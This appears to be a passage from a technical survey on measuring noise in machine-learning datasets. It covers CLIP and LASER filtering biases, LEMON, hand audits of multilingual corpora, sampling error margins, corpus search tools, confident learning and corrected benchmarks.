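The software guessed these groups, and its mistakes may differ between them. The gaps also don't prove that CLIP scored good pairs wrongly, since some groups may appear more often on sites with careless alt text. A fairer test would compare pass rates among pairs that people had judged correct, but Hong and colleagues didn't have such ratings.

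The cause is clearer for language. CLIP was trained mostly on English text, and 48% of the pairs with English text passed, compared with 30% overall. By these figures, the English share of the pairs rose from 36% to about 57%. An accurate caption in a language that was rare in CLIP's training data can get the same low score as a wrong caption in English.

### Scores that favour machine translation

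Sentence embeddings give machine translations higher similarity scores than human ones. Thompson and colleagues took sentences that both professional translators and five online systems had translated, and used LASER to compare each translation with the original. The machine translations scored higher in all seven translation directions, by an average of about 2.8 percentage points. From English to Japanese, the average score was 82.7% for machine translations and 78.8% for human ones, so a threshold of 80% would pass the typical machine translation and reject the typical human one.

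Thompson and colleagues think this is because LASER is based on a small translation model. When a translator rearranges a sentence to make it sound natural, the result is less like the word-for-word version such a model would produce. Raising the threshold would worsen the problem by discarding more of the free translations and keeping the literal ones.

### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

An alignment score is calculated from each pair alone. *LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the rest of the dataset. In one example, a photograph of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view". *LEMON* finds the images most similar to the photograph and compares their captions with this one. Most of those captions will mention trains, so the plane caption stands out. *LEMON* then finds the captions most similar to the plane caption and compares their images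 with the photograph. Most of those images will show planes, so the train stands out too.

For an image $x$ with caption $y$, the suspicion score is

$$s = d(x,y) + \beta\, s_n + \gamma\, s_m.$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is 1 minus the CLIP score, $s_n$ is the average distance from $y$ to the captions of the $k$ nearest images, and $s_m$ is the average distance from $x$ to the images of the $k$ nearest captions. Both averages give less weight to distant neighbours and to neighbours whose own image and caption match poorly. The numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the neighbours count, and setting both to zero reduces the measure to the ordinary CLIP score.

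Zhang and colleagues tested LEMON on four datasets after replacing 40% of the captions with captions from other images. They ran it once with fixed settings and once with settings tuned on examples with known errors. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen mismatched pair looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | CLIP score alone | LEMON, fixed | LEMON, tuned |
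|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flickr30k (photographs) | 94.8% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
| COCO (photographs) | 93.8% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Film posters and plot summaries | 85.1% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Chest X-rays and reports | 64.1% | 66.3% | 70.4% |

Without tuning, LEMON did worse than the plain CLIP score on every dataset except the X-rays. Tuning took only 100 to 500 examples with known errors, which someone could label in a few days at most.

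The choice of embedding model mattered more than the use of neighbours. The X-ray results in the table come from a CLIP model trained on a broad range of biomedical images. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained one from scratch on the X-ray dataset, including its mismatched reports, the plain score rose from 64.1% to 76.5%. With a model that other researchers had trained on the clean version of the dataset, the plain score reached 88.4%, and adding neighbours raised it only to 88.5%.

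Swapped captions are artificial errors, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for real ones. They checked by hand the 200 items that each method rated most suspicious, without knowing which method had picked each item. In Flickr30k, 41.0% of the items LEMON picked had real errors, compared with 32.5% for the CLIP score. In COCO, the figures were 25.5% and 19.5%. The 95% intervals overlap in both datasets, though LEMON also did better in two datasets of labelled images.

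Most of the pairs that LEMON found most suspicious were therefore fine. People wrote the captions in both datasets, so real errors are scarce and false alarms are common, as in the search for rare languages. Zhang and colleagues warn that the false alarms can include rare concepts, dialect phrases and images of minority groups. They recommend having an expert review the flagged pairs instead of deleting them automatically.

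### Correcting or replacing the text

Some researchers try to repair suspect pairs rather than discard them. Yang and colleagues first treat as correct the pairs that a model easily learns early in training. They then compare each doubtful pair with these trusted ones. If its image is close to a trusted image but the two captions are far apart, the pair gets a low match score. The score runs from 0 to 1, so a weakly matched pair can still contribute to training.

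In *Intra-Modal Neighbors Never Lie*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) replace a caption's embedding with a blend of the caption embeddings of trusted images that look similar. If a photograph of a golden retriever has the caption "a sleeping cat", those images would mostly show other dogs. The blend is less sensitive to one bad neighbour than copying a single caption would be. Han, Wang and colleagues take a trained CLIP model and train it further to undo what it learned from mismatched pairs. They treat a preset share of each batch, the pairs with the lowest similarity, as mismatched.

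All three methods depend on a model to identify reliable pairs. This works when errors are random, because a random wrong caption is hard to learn and scores low, but the methods are less likely to catch systematic errors. For example, a book cover with its title as the caption is easy for CLIP to match, so it would probably count as a reliable pair.

Another option is to replace the web caption with one written by a model. *MONET* (2026), which presents an image dataset, tested this on 5,000 images. People saw an image with two captions, chosen from the original and the outputs of four models, and were asked which was better. They preferred the longer captions, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3-8B, to both the originals and the shorter captions from Florence-2. Alignment scores from three embedding models agreed with this ranking. But the ranking left out votes that neither caption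 was accurate, so it shows which captions people preferred, not how many were wrong.

A web caption may have nothing to do with its image, whereas a generated caption is more likely to describe the image mostly correctly but add a detail that isn't there. Rating the whole pair as matched or mismatched would miss this error, so *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports checks of single claims. Seven volunteers judged whether images from Conceptual 12M, a larger dataset related to Conceptual Captions, supported claims sampled from new captions. For captions from the paper's own method, they answered "yes" in 78% of 111 judgments, "uncertain" in 20% and never "no". For captions from the model Qwen3-VL-8B, they answered "yes" in 70% of only 20 judgments, "uncertain" in 25% and "no" in 5%, which is one judgment.

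Longer captions give a model more to learn from, but they are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a caption with ten claims is fully correct only about 60% of the time.

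## What can be learned by inspecting a small sample by hand?

Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen lines of a dataset can estimate its noise rate to within about ten percentage points, whether the dataset has a hundred thousand lines or ten billion. That is precise enough to identify a very bad dataset. Kreutzer and colleagues audited samples from 205 corpora in five public datasets, where a corpus is the part of a dataset in one language or language pair. In 87 of the samples, fewer than half of the lines were correct.

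### An audit of 205 corpora

Three of the datasets, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, contain sentences paired with their supposed translations. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, contain text in one language at a time. Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers from the language-technology community, who together were proficient in about 70 languages. The researchers concentrated on the smallest corpora in each dataset and on languages a volunteer spoke. They took a random sample of 100 lines from each corpus, or every line if there were fewer, and one volunteer rated each line.

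Under the lenient rules described earlier, boilerplate, clumsy translations and single words counted as correct. The error codes covered translations that don't match, text in the wrong language and text that isn't language at all. When nobody spoke the language, volunteers searched the web for a whole line, which often led to the page it came from, and that page might name its language. They also checked the numbers in the two halves of a pair, since different numbers indicated a bad match.

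The table gives the average result for each dataset, counting every corpus equally:

| Dataset | Corpora audited | Correct | Wrong translation | Wrong language | Not language | Corpora under half correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 29% | 9% | 31% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 68% | 6% | 2% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | – | 6% | 7% | 11 |
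| mC4 | 48 | 72% | – | 16% | 11% | 9 |

WikiMatrix did worst because Wikipedia articles on the same subject in two languages are often not translations of each other. Software that looks for similar sentences therefore finds pairs with the same structure but different facts. In one pair from the audit, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, and the Dutch sentence names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

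Fifteen samples had no correct lines. Nine of them came from corpora with fewer than 100 lines, which the volunteers read in full. OSCAR's Central Bikol corpus, for example, was a single line that wasn't language. The other six corpora had between 25,000 and 5.6 million lines.

Some faults are so regular that a reader can spot them in a few lines. Kreutzer and colleagues also checked the language codes in JW300, a sixth dataset, and found that 48 of its 417 codes belonged to sign languages. The text under those codes was ordinary writing, mostly in English or Spanish. They suspect that the crawled pages had videos with sign-language interpretation.

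### Two averages from one audit

CCAligned's score of 29% rises to 54% if each language counts in proportion to its size. If $c_l$ is the share of correct lines in language $l$, $N_l$ the number of lines in it and $L$ the number of languages, the two averages are

$$\text{equal weights: } \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} c_l \qquad\qquad \text{weights by size: } \frac{\sum_{l} N_l\, c_l}{\sum_{l} N_l}.$$

The average quality across corpora depends on whether they are weighted equally or by size. In the samples from CCAligned, 58% of the Spanish pairs were correct and none of the Tswana pairs were. The average for the two is 29% with equal weights but 58% when weighted by size, because CCAligned has 98 million Spanish pairs and only 71,000 Tswana ones.

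The 54% is the more useful figure for someone training a single model on the whole dataset, because most of the training pairs will come from the big languages. The 29% is a better guide to the quality of a typical language on the list. Neither figure is much use to someone building a Tswana translator, who needs the result for Tswana.

Both averages describe only the 65 audited languages, out of 119 paired with English, and Kreutzer and colleagues did not choose those 65 at random. Spanish, German and Italian make up about half of the pairs in the audited corpora, so about 300 of the 8,000 lines that volunteers read determine about half of the weighted average.

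The same imbalance helps explain why nobody had reported these problems earlier. English accounts for 36% of the sentences in mC4, and the eight largest languages for over 63%. A random sample of 100 sentences from the whole dataset would include about 36 in English and have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any from the Yoruba corpus, so checking the Yoruba corpus requires a separate sample.

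### The same dataset, checked by its makers

*CCAligned* (El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2019) had reported a much better result. It paired web pages whose addresses became identical once the language codes were removed, such as the English and French versions of the same page. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample of 180, with 30 pairs from each of six languages. By majority vote, 84.4% of the pairs matched. A second look at some of the rejected pairs raised this to 94.5%.

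The second look was reasonable because some pages had changed since the crawl, and some annotators had rejected pairs in which one page was a shortened version of the other. But it covered only rejected pairs, so the share of accepted pairs could only go up. A fair recheck would also have included some of the accepted pairs.

A bigger reason for the gap is that El-Kishky and colleagues checked pairs of pages, while Kreutzer and colleagues checked pairs of sentences. Software had split the matched pages at line breaks and then used embeddings to match the pieces, which added new errors. For German, the adjusted figure for pages was 96.7%, but only 62% of the sentence pairs in the later audit were correct, and this lower figure is the relevant one for someone training a translation model on the sentences.

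### Why 100 lines can be enough

Suppose a share $p$ of a dataset's lines are faulty, and someone reads $n$ lines chosen at random. In 95% of such samples, the share of faulty lines will fall within about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true share. With $p$ = 50% and $n$ = 100, this is 9.8 percentage points, so a reader who finds 50 faulty lines can put the true rate at roughly 40% to 60%. To halve the margin, someone has to read four times as many lines. A margin of one point takes about 9,600.

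The formula does not include the size of the dataset, $N$. Strictly, it should, because a person who has read half the lines is uncertain only about the other half. The correction multiplies the margin by about $\sqrt{1-n/N}$. For a corpus of 200 lines, it reduces the margin from 9.8 points to about 7, but for a million lines it makes almost no difference. A random sample of 100 lines therefore gives about as precise an estimate of the mix of good and bad lines in a dataset of a billion lines as in one of a million, with margins that differ by less than a thousandth of a point.

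With a margin of error of ten percentage points, a hand-checked sample can show that CCAligned's Swedish pairs (97% correct) are clearly better than its Oromo pairs (2%), but not whether mC4's French (92%) is better than its German (91%).

The calculation works only if every line has the same chance of selection. Reading only the top of a file is risky because builders often sort their data. Oepen and colleagues, for example, sort HPLT 3.0 by an estimated quality score before publishing it. In *Quality Does Matter*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues ranked web-mined translation pairs in English, Sinhala and Tamil by similarity, and found that quality differed significantly between portions of the same ranked corpus.

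### When the sample contains no faults

A sample with no faults can only put an upper limit on a dataset's fault rate. If a share $p$ of lines are faulty, the chance of missing them all in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 draws, this chance falls to 5% when $p$ is 2.95%. A reader who finds no faults in 100 lines can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. For other sample sizes, $3/n$ is a good approximation of this limit.

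The rule also applies to samples with nothing correct. The largest of the 15 corpora whose samples had no correct lines was CCAligned's Arabic in Latin script, with 5.6 million pairs. Up to 3% of those pairs, or over 160,000, could still be correct, but they would be hard to find.

The main weakness of small samples is that they can easily miss rare harms. Volunteers found no offensive lines among the 2,214 they read from ParaCrawl. Even if those lines had been a random sample of the whole dataset, which they weren't, the result would be compatible with a rate of 0.14%, or about 700,000 offensive pairs out of 521 million. Similarly, if one in 100,000 documents in a dataset of a billion contains someone's medical records, there are 10,000 such documents, but a sample of 100 has only a 0.1% chance of including one. People would have to read about 300,000 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing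 at least one.

### When the raters make mistakes

All of this assumes that raters are right. Two numbers describe how often they are. Sensitivity is the share of faulty lines that a rater marks as faulty, which is the same thing as recall. Specificity is the share of sound lines that a rater passes. A rater with low sensitivity misses faults, and one with low specificity raises false alarms. With these two numbers, the correction used earlier for counts of AI-generated text works for human raters too. The true noise rate is

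$$\frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose a rater marks 14% of lines as faulty, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula gives a true fault rate of 0.09/0.75, or 12%. To check this, take 1,000 lines, 120 of them faulty. The rater catches 96 of the faulty lines and wrongly flags 44 of the 880 sound ones, for a total of 140 flagged lines, or 14%.

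The correction also widens the margin of error, because it divides the margin by 0.75 too. With 100 lines, 14% give or take 7 points becomes 12% give or take 9. If this rater had flagged only 3% of the lines, the formula would give a negative rate, because a rater with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags about 5% of clean lines. The sample would then provide no evidence of noise.

Measuring a rater's sensitivity and specificity requires a better judge to rate some of the same lines. Kreutzer and colleagues did something close to this by having people who didn't speak a language rate lines that speakers had already rated. On average, the two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a CCAligned line was correct. Kreutzer and colleagues took this as strong evidence that people can rate lines well without being proficient in the language.

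For some languages, the overall agreement rate overstates how well non-speakers can judge lines, because it mixes sensitivity with specificity. For Javanese, the non-speaker agreed with the speaker on 92% of lines, but the speaker had marked 95% as faulty, so rejecting every line unread would have given 95% agreement. The 91% agreement for Spanish is stronger evidence, because 58% of the lines in that sample were correct. For Turkish, agreement was only 64%, while rejecting every line would have given about 55%. Non-speakers can clearly identify a corpus that is mostly junk, but they are less reliable at judging whether a plausible line is translated correctly.

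### Later inspections

In *Quality Beyond A Glance*, van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with paid professional translators. The study covered four datasets of translation pairs and 11 European languages, with 200 pairs for each available combination of dataset and language. The translators saw the pairs in random order without knowing which dataset each came from. On average, they judged 31% of the CCAligned pairs to be reasonable translations, compared with 38% for CCMatrix, 51% for ParaCrawl and 64% for the newer version of MaCoCu, a smaller and more heavily cleaned dataset.

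CCAligned's 31% is close to the earlier 29% largely by coincidence. Van Noord and colleagues used a stricter rule. They did not count boilerplate or poor translations as reasonable, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues counted them as correct. Including them raises CCAligned's new score to 54% and ParaCrawl's to 66%. The many very small languages in the earlier audit lowered its CCAligned score.

The professionals also disagreed a good deal. Two translators gave the same label to 80.5% of the Serbian pairs but only 45% of the Turkish ones. Van Noord and colleagues report that Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.22 for Maltese to 0.71 for Serbian. Maltese had the lowest kappa even though its translators agreed on 55% of pairs, because most Maltese pairs were good and two people who mostly choose "reasonable"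 will often agree by chance.

For web text in single languages, the closest successor is the inspection of HPLT v2 described earlier. Burchell and colleagues showed inspectors up to 1,000 characters of each document. The inspectors marked about 10% of documents as unnatural on average, with rates ranging from 0% in Bengali to 28% in Asturian. Pornographic text made up 0–2% in most languages and 6% in Turkish.

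In the earlier audit, about half of the mC4 lines that volunteers read for Marathi were in the wrong language, compared with 3% of the HPLT v2 documents read for Marathi. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, but part of it may come from comparing lines with documents, since a mostly Marathi page can contain English lines.

To find out which crawls gave the best text, Burchell and colleagues also drew 50 documents per language from each of four groups: older and newer crawls from Common Crawl and from the Internet Archive. Fifty documents were too few to show which group was best for any one language. When they pooled all 22 languages, documents from the newer Common Crawl group were about half as likely to be unnatural as the rest. The four groups supply about 52% of the text in HPLT v2, and the inspection did not cover the other half.

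For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues inspected an average of 348 documents per language and published 95% intervals. They estimated that 19–31% of Asturian documents were in the wrong language, compared with 25–38% in the previous release. These intervals overlap, so the samples don't establish that the newer language detector helped. Their interval for unnatural Czech text was 24–30%, but the two Czech inspectors arrived at 34% and 1%, both outside it. The interval accounts only for chance in which documents were sampled, so reading more documents would narrow it without reducing the disagreement between the inspectors.

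Hand ratings only partly predict how useful a dataset is for training. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their ratings with the scores of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Across 21 languages, the rank correlation between the share of correct lines and the quality of translation into English was 0.44. The correlation was 0.66 for corpus size and 0.73 for the estimated number of correct lines, which depends on both share and size. *Do Language Models Care about Text Quality?* (2024) found a weaker connection. People rated text from MaCoCu and OSCAR highest, but the language models with the best test scores had trained on CC100.

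### Searching every document

Software can search a whole dataset for things too rare to turn up in a sample. Kreutzer and colleagues report that Dodge and colleagues searched C4, the English counterpart of mC4, this way in 2021 and found machine-translated text, as well as questions from the benchmarks researchers use to test models. A model trained on the test questions can score well without the skill they are supposed to measure.

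*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents tools for counting and searching, and applies them to several well-known datasets, including C4, which has 365 million documents. The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, so a user can look up how many documents mention a phrase or a combination of words. Counting also showed that the shortest of The Pile's 211 million documents has no tokens. A reader with a sample of 100 would probably never have come across that document.

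Newer tools handle far more text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds passages in a language model's output that also occur word for word in its trillions of tokens of training data. The system uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the software can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

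Suffix arrays take up a lot of storage. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) searched internet-scale collections for benchmark questions using a compressed index 7% as large as a suffix array and 44% as large as the text itself. Exact search misses reworded questions, so *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) adds a search for similar wording. On a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

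Searching a whole dataset avoids sampling error, but someone has to know what to look for. No query can find every "wrong translation" or "false statement". A match isn't necessarily a fault either, since a page containing a sexual term may be a medical leaflet. For images, the recognition software also makes mistakes, as did the text-recognition program that Lin and colleagues ran on nearly 2 billion LAION images.

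People can combine searching with random sampling by reading a sample of the matches. Suppose a search for phrases typical of medical records finds 50,000 documents in an invented collection of a billion. Someone reads 400 of them at random and finds that 20% are medical records. That gives an estimate of 10,000 medical records among the matches, with a 95% interval of roughly 8,000 to 12,000. Reading the 400 documents takes a few days. Without the search, someone would have to read 300,000 random documents to be reasonably sure of finding even one medical record. The estimate leaves out any records that don't contain the phrases.

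## How does confident learning estimate the share of wrong labels?

Confident learning estimates how many of a dataset's labels are wrong, and which ones, by comparing the recorded labels with a model's predictions. A random sample can show that about 9% of the labels are wrong, but not which ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) assembled the method from several older techniques in *Confident Learning* and released it as free software called cleanlab.

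### Predictions and thresholds

The method needs a prediction for each example from a model that did not train on it, because a model trained many times on a dog labelled "cat" may predict "cat" only because it has memorized the label. Northcutt and colleagues used cross-validation to get these predictions. They split the dataset into four parts, trained a model on three of them and recorded its predictions for the fourth, then repeated this until they had predictions for every part. This requires four extra rounds of training, which took about 23 minutes of GPU time for a small image model in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026).

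The simplest way to use these predictions is to flag every example whose most probable label differs from the recorded one, but this is unreliable when the model tends to give some classes higher probabilities than others. If cats are much more common than dogs, the model may give "cat" the higher probability for ambiguous examples, and the rule will flag many correctly labelled dogs.

Confident learning therefore gives each label its own threshold, which is the average probability that the model gives to that label among the examples that carry it. If $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$ and $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the predicted probability of label $j$ for example $x$, the threshold is

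$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}_j(x).$$

Suppose the threshold is 80% for "cat" and 65% for "dog". A picture labelled "cat" that gets 70% for "dog" counts as probably a dog. One that gets 55% for "dog" and 45% for "cat" reaches neither threshold, so it doesn't count as either, although the simple rule would have flagged it. If a picture reaches more than one threshold, the method picks the label with the highest probability.

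### A worked example

Take 100 pictures, 60 labelled cat and 40 labelled dog. Counting the pictures that reach a threshold gives this table, which Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint:

| | Probably cat | Probably dog | Counted | All with this label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled cat | 45 | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| Labelled dog | 2 | 28 | 30 | 40 |

Twenty pictures reached neither threshold. The method assumes that they divide in the same proportions as the counted pictures with the same label, so it multiplies the first row by 60/50 and the second by 40/30:

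| | Estimated cats | Estimated dogs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled cat | 54.0 | 6.0 | 60 |
| Labelled dog | 2.7 | 37.3 | 40 |
| Total | 56.7 | 43.3 | 100 |

The wrong labels are in the two cells off the diagonal, where the recorded and estimated labels differ. They add up to 8.7 pictures, so the estimated noise rate is 8.7%. In general, if $C_{ij}$ is the number of examples labelled $i$ that probably belong to class $j$, $n_i$ the number labelled $i$ and $n$ the size of the dataset, then

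$$\text{noise rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} n_i\,\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}.$$

The second table also estimates the rate of each kind of mistake. About 14% of the dogs (6 of 43.3) have the label "cat", while only 5% of the cats (2.7 of 56.7) have the label "dog".

One way to find the errors is to check the seven pictures in the off-diagonal cells of the first table. Another is to score each picture by the probability of its recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label, and check the nine with the lowest scores.

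The 20 uncounted pictures make the estimate less reliable, because the model was least sure about them. Rescaling assumes that about 1.7 of them have wrong labels. If five do, and the model was right about all the counted pictures, the noise rate is 12% rather than 8.7%.

### What the theorem guarantees

Confident learning assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class, so every picture of a dog is equally likely to be labelled "cat". If that chance is 14%, the best possible prediction of a dog picture's recorded label is 86% "dog" and 14% "cat", whatever the picture looks like.

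Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the method can find all the wrong labels and no others, and estimate the noise rate correctly apart from rounding, even if the model is imperfect. The proof requires each label to be more common in its own class than in any other. Each predicted probability must also fall on the same side of its threshold as the ideal prediction, and no example may reach two thresholds. Suppose a dog is labelled "fox", the threshold for "dog" is 80% and the ideal prediction is 90%. The model's probability for "dog" can then be up to 10 points too low, as long as its probability for "fox" stays below the "fox" threshold.

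Nobody can check these conditions on a real dataset without the true labels, and there are good reasons to expect the conditions to fail. Real errors often depend on the example, as with the dogs in low-contrast photographs described earlier. Models can also learn systematic errors, so that their predictions agree with the wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that confident learning estimated the share of wrong labels in a collection of scanned documents at 2.0% to 6.0%, while a full review found 11.8%.

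A weak model can cause the opposite problem, because its wrong predictions can lead confident learning to flag correct labels. In *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, Kertész (2021) ran confident learning on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with ten different models. With the weakest model, which classified 56% of the images correctly, the method flagged 13,716 images (27%). With the strongest, which classified 81% correctly, it flagged 4,658 (9%). The labels were the same each time, so the difference came from the choice of model alone.

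### Ten well-known test sets

In the best-known use of the method, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied it to the test sets of ten image, text and sound datasets that researchers commonly used to compare models. They then showed flagged examples to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Five workers saw each example and chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The example counted as an error if fewer than three chose the recorded label.

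The table shows six of the ten datasets. For QuickDraw, the workers checked a random sample of 2,500 flagged drawings, and for the others they checked every flagged example.

| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed among those checked | Estimated errors in the whole set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |
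| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels they checked. This share is the method's precision, as the workers judged it. Precision was lowest on MNIST, where errors are so rare that false alarms easily outnumber them. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%.

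Not all of these errors have an obvious correction. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, a majority of workers chose the label the model suggested for only 1,428. For 597, a majority said that both labels were right, and for 293, a majority said that neither was. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 598.

### Errors that the method did not flag

The 3.3% is a lower bound because the workers never saw the unflagged examples, which can also be mislabeled. To see how much this mattered, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one flagged and one unflagged ImageNet image from each class, where both existed. The experts looked up unfamiliar species and objects, and averaged 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' five.

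They judged 41% of the flagged images to be wrong, compared with 16% of the unflagged ones, so flagging made the search more efficient. But about 89% of the images were unflagged, and 16% of those is roughly 14% of the whole set. Adding the 5.83% found earlier gives an error rate of about 20%. By this estimate, confident learning flagged fewer than a third of the errors.

The 20% estimate depends heavily on what counts as an error. More than half of the errors in the unflagged sample were images that showed both the recorded class and the model's alternative. Treating all such images as correct, flagged or not, lowers the estimate to about 11%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) got a similar result without relying on flags. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they had a team of seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images, marking every object that stood out. They found that about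 12% of the original labels were wrong, and that 3.8% of the images contained nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Newer audits have the same limitation when they check only suspicious items. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions where one system's confident answer disagreed with the answer key, so the test's overall error rate is still unknown.

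### Larger models and systematic errors

Northcutt and colleagues also tested 34 published models on the 1,428 ImageNet images that had an agreed correction. NASNet-large matched the original labels most often, on 20% of these images. With 1,000 classes, chance would produce far fewer matches, so the model had probably learned some of the same mistakes the labellers made. Against the corrected labels, it fell to 29th place with 66% accuracy, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first with 82%.

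Model size does not fully explain the rankings. Two published versions of the same model, ResNet-50, came 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels, and the older AlexNet came last. Northcutt and colleagues had also used a ResNet-50 to flag images and suggest new labels, which may have favoured models with similar predictions. They did not establish whether the larger models picked up the errors during training or through developers tuning them to score well on the original test labels.

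The new annotations from Volkov and colleagues provide a separate check. They include 2,763 images with a single correct label that differs from the original. EVA-02, a strong model trained on ImageNet's labels, was right on 36% of these images, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, was right on 46%. Across all single-label images, EVA-02 was well ahead, at 92% against 78%. This fits the idea that models trained on a dataset learn its systematic errors. However, the annotators could see suggestions from other AI models, which may have shifted some of the new labels towards what such models predict.

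On the whole ImageNet test set, correcting the labels left the ranking of the 34 models largely unchanged, because the corrected images made up only 2.9% of those with a usable label. Northcutt and colleagues then simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images at random. If $N$ is the share of images that originally had a wrong label, a model's accuracy on the corrected labels is

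$$A = N A_{\text{corrected}} + (1-N)A_{\text{rest}},$$

where the two accuracies on the right are for the corrected images and for the rest. Suppose a large model scores 66% on the corrected images and 80% on the rest, and a small one scores 82% and 79%. The large model is ahead when $N$ is 3%, by 79.6% to 79.1%. At 9%, the small one leads by 79.3% to 78.7%.

In the study's simulation, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the share of wrong labels reached about 9%. A similar reversal occurred on CIFAR-10, but that result is much less reliable because only 18 images in the test set had an agreed correction.

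### Corrections to recent benchmarks

Confident learning is still used for classification, and *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) applies it to three Russian text datasets. But it needs a fixed set of classes to count, which many tests of language models lack because their answers are free-form. People who audit those tests often use models to flag suspicious items for experts to review. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that when models were more than 95% confident that a recorded label was wrong, it was wrong in over two-thirds of cases.

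Several recent audits have found far more errors than the 2021 study. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers tests in which a model turns a question into a database query. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) covers two tests of translating English into formal logic.

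| Audit | Items found faulty | Change in scores after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% of 498 | −7% to +31% in relative terms, on 100 questions from the full BIRD development set |
| Zhai and colleagues | 46% repaired, another 28% uncertain | +7 to +10 points on average |
| *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* | About 42% of 375 | +11 to +23 points |
| Volkov and colleagues, ImageNet | About 12% of 50,000 | +5 to +6 points for general-purpose models, at most +1.2 for models trained on ImageNet |

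Some of these gains have more than one cause. Volkov and colleagues accepted any correct label when an image showed several objects, which made the test easier as well as more accurate. Zhai and colleagues fixed unclear questions as well as wrong answers, and a clearer question can be easier to solve. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, scores rose by 30 to 40 points.

In the database tests, corrections can also change which system looks best. In one BIRD question, the user asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the official query also counts kindergarten. Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 questions and tested 16 systems on them. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from 7th place to 1st, and others moved by up to nine places. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full test, but only 0.32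 with the ranking on the corrected sample. A sample of 100 questions is too small to rank systems with similar scores reliably, but it is enough to cast doubt on the published ranking.

When model predictions determine which labels people review, the corrections can favour similar models. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, corrected a test of which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They flagged an item if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 gave a different answer from its label. Three lexicographers, working independently, reviewed the 363 flagged items out of 4,917, changing 211 labels and removing 56 items. They reviewed only flagged items, so wrong labels that matched the models' answers stayed in the test. Philippov and colleagues point out that 211 out of 363 is not the test's error rate. The corrections still matter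 because the best models now score about 95% and are often less than a percentage point apart.

Tests that deliberately collect difficult examples can also collect wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new ImageNet annotations and found that 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images that all 66 models trained on ImageNet had missed. ImageNet-Hard, a more difficult test, was built from images that a CLIP model got wrong in all 324 crops. About half of the test comes from ImageNet, and 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers.

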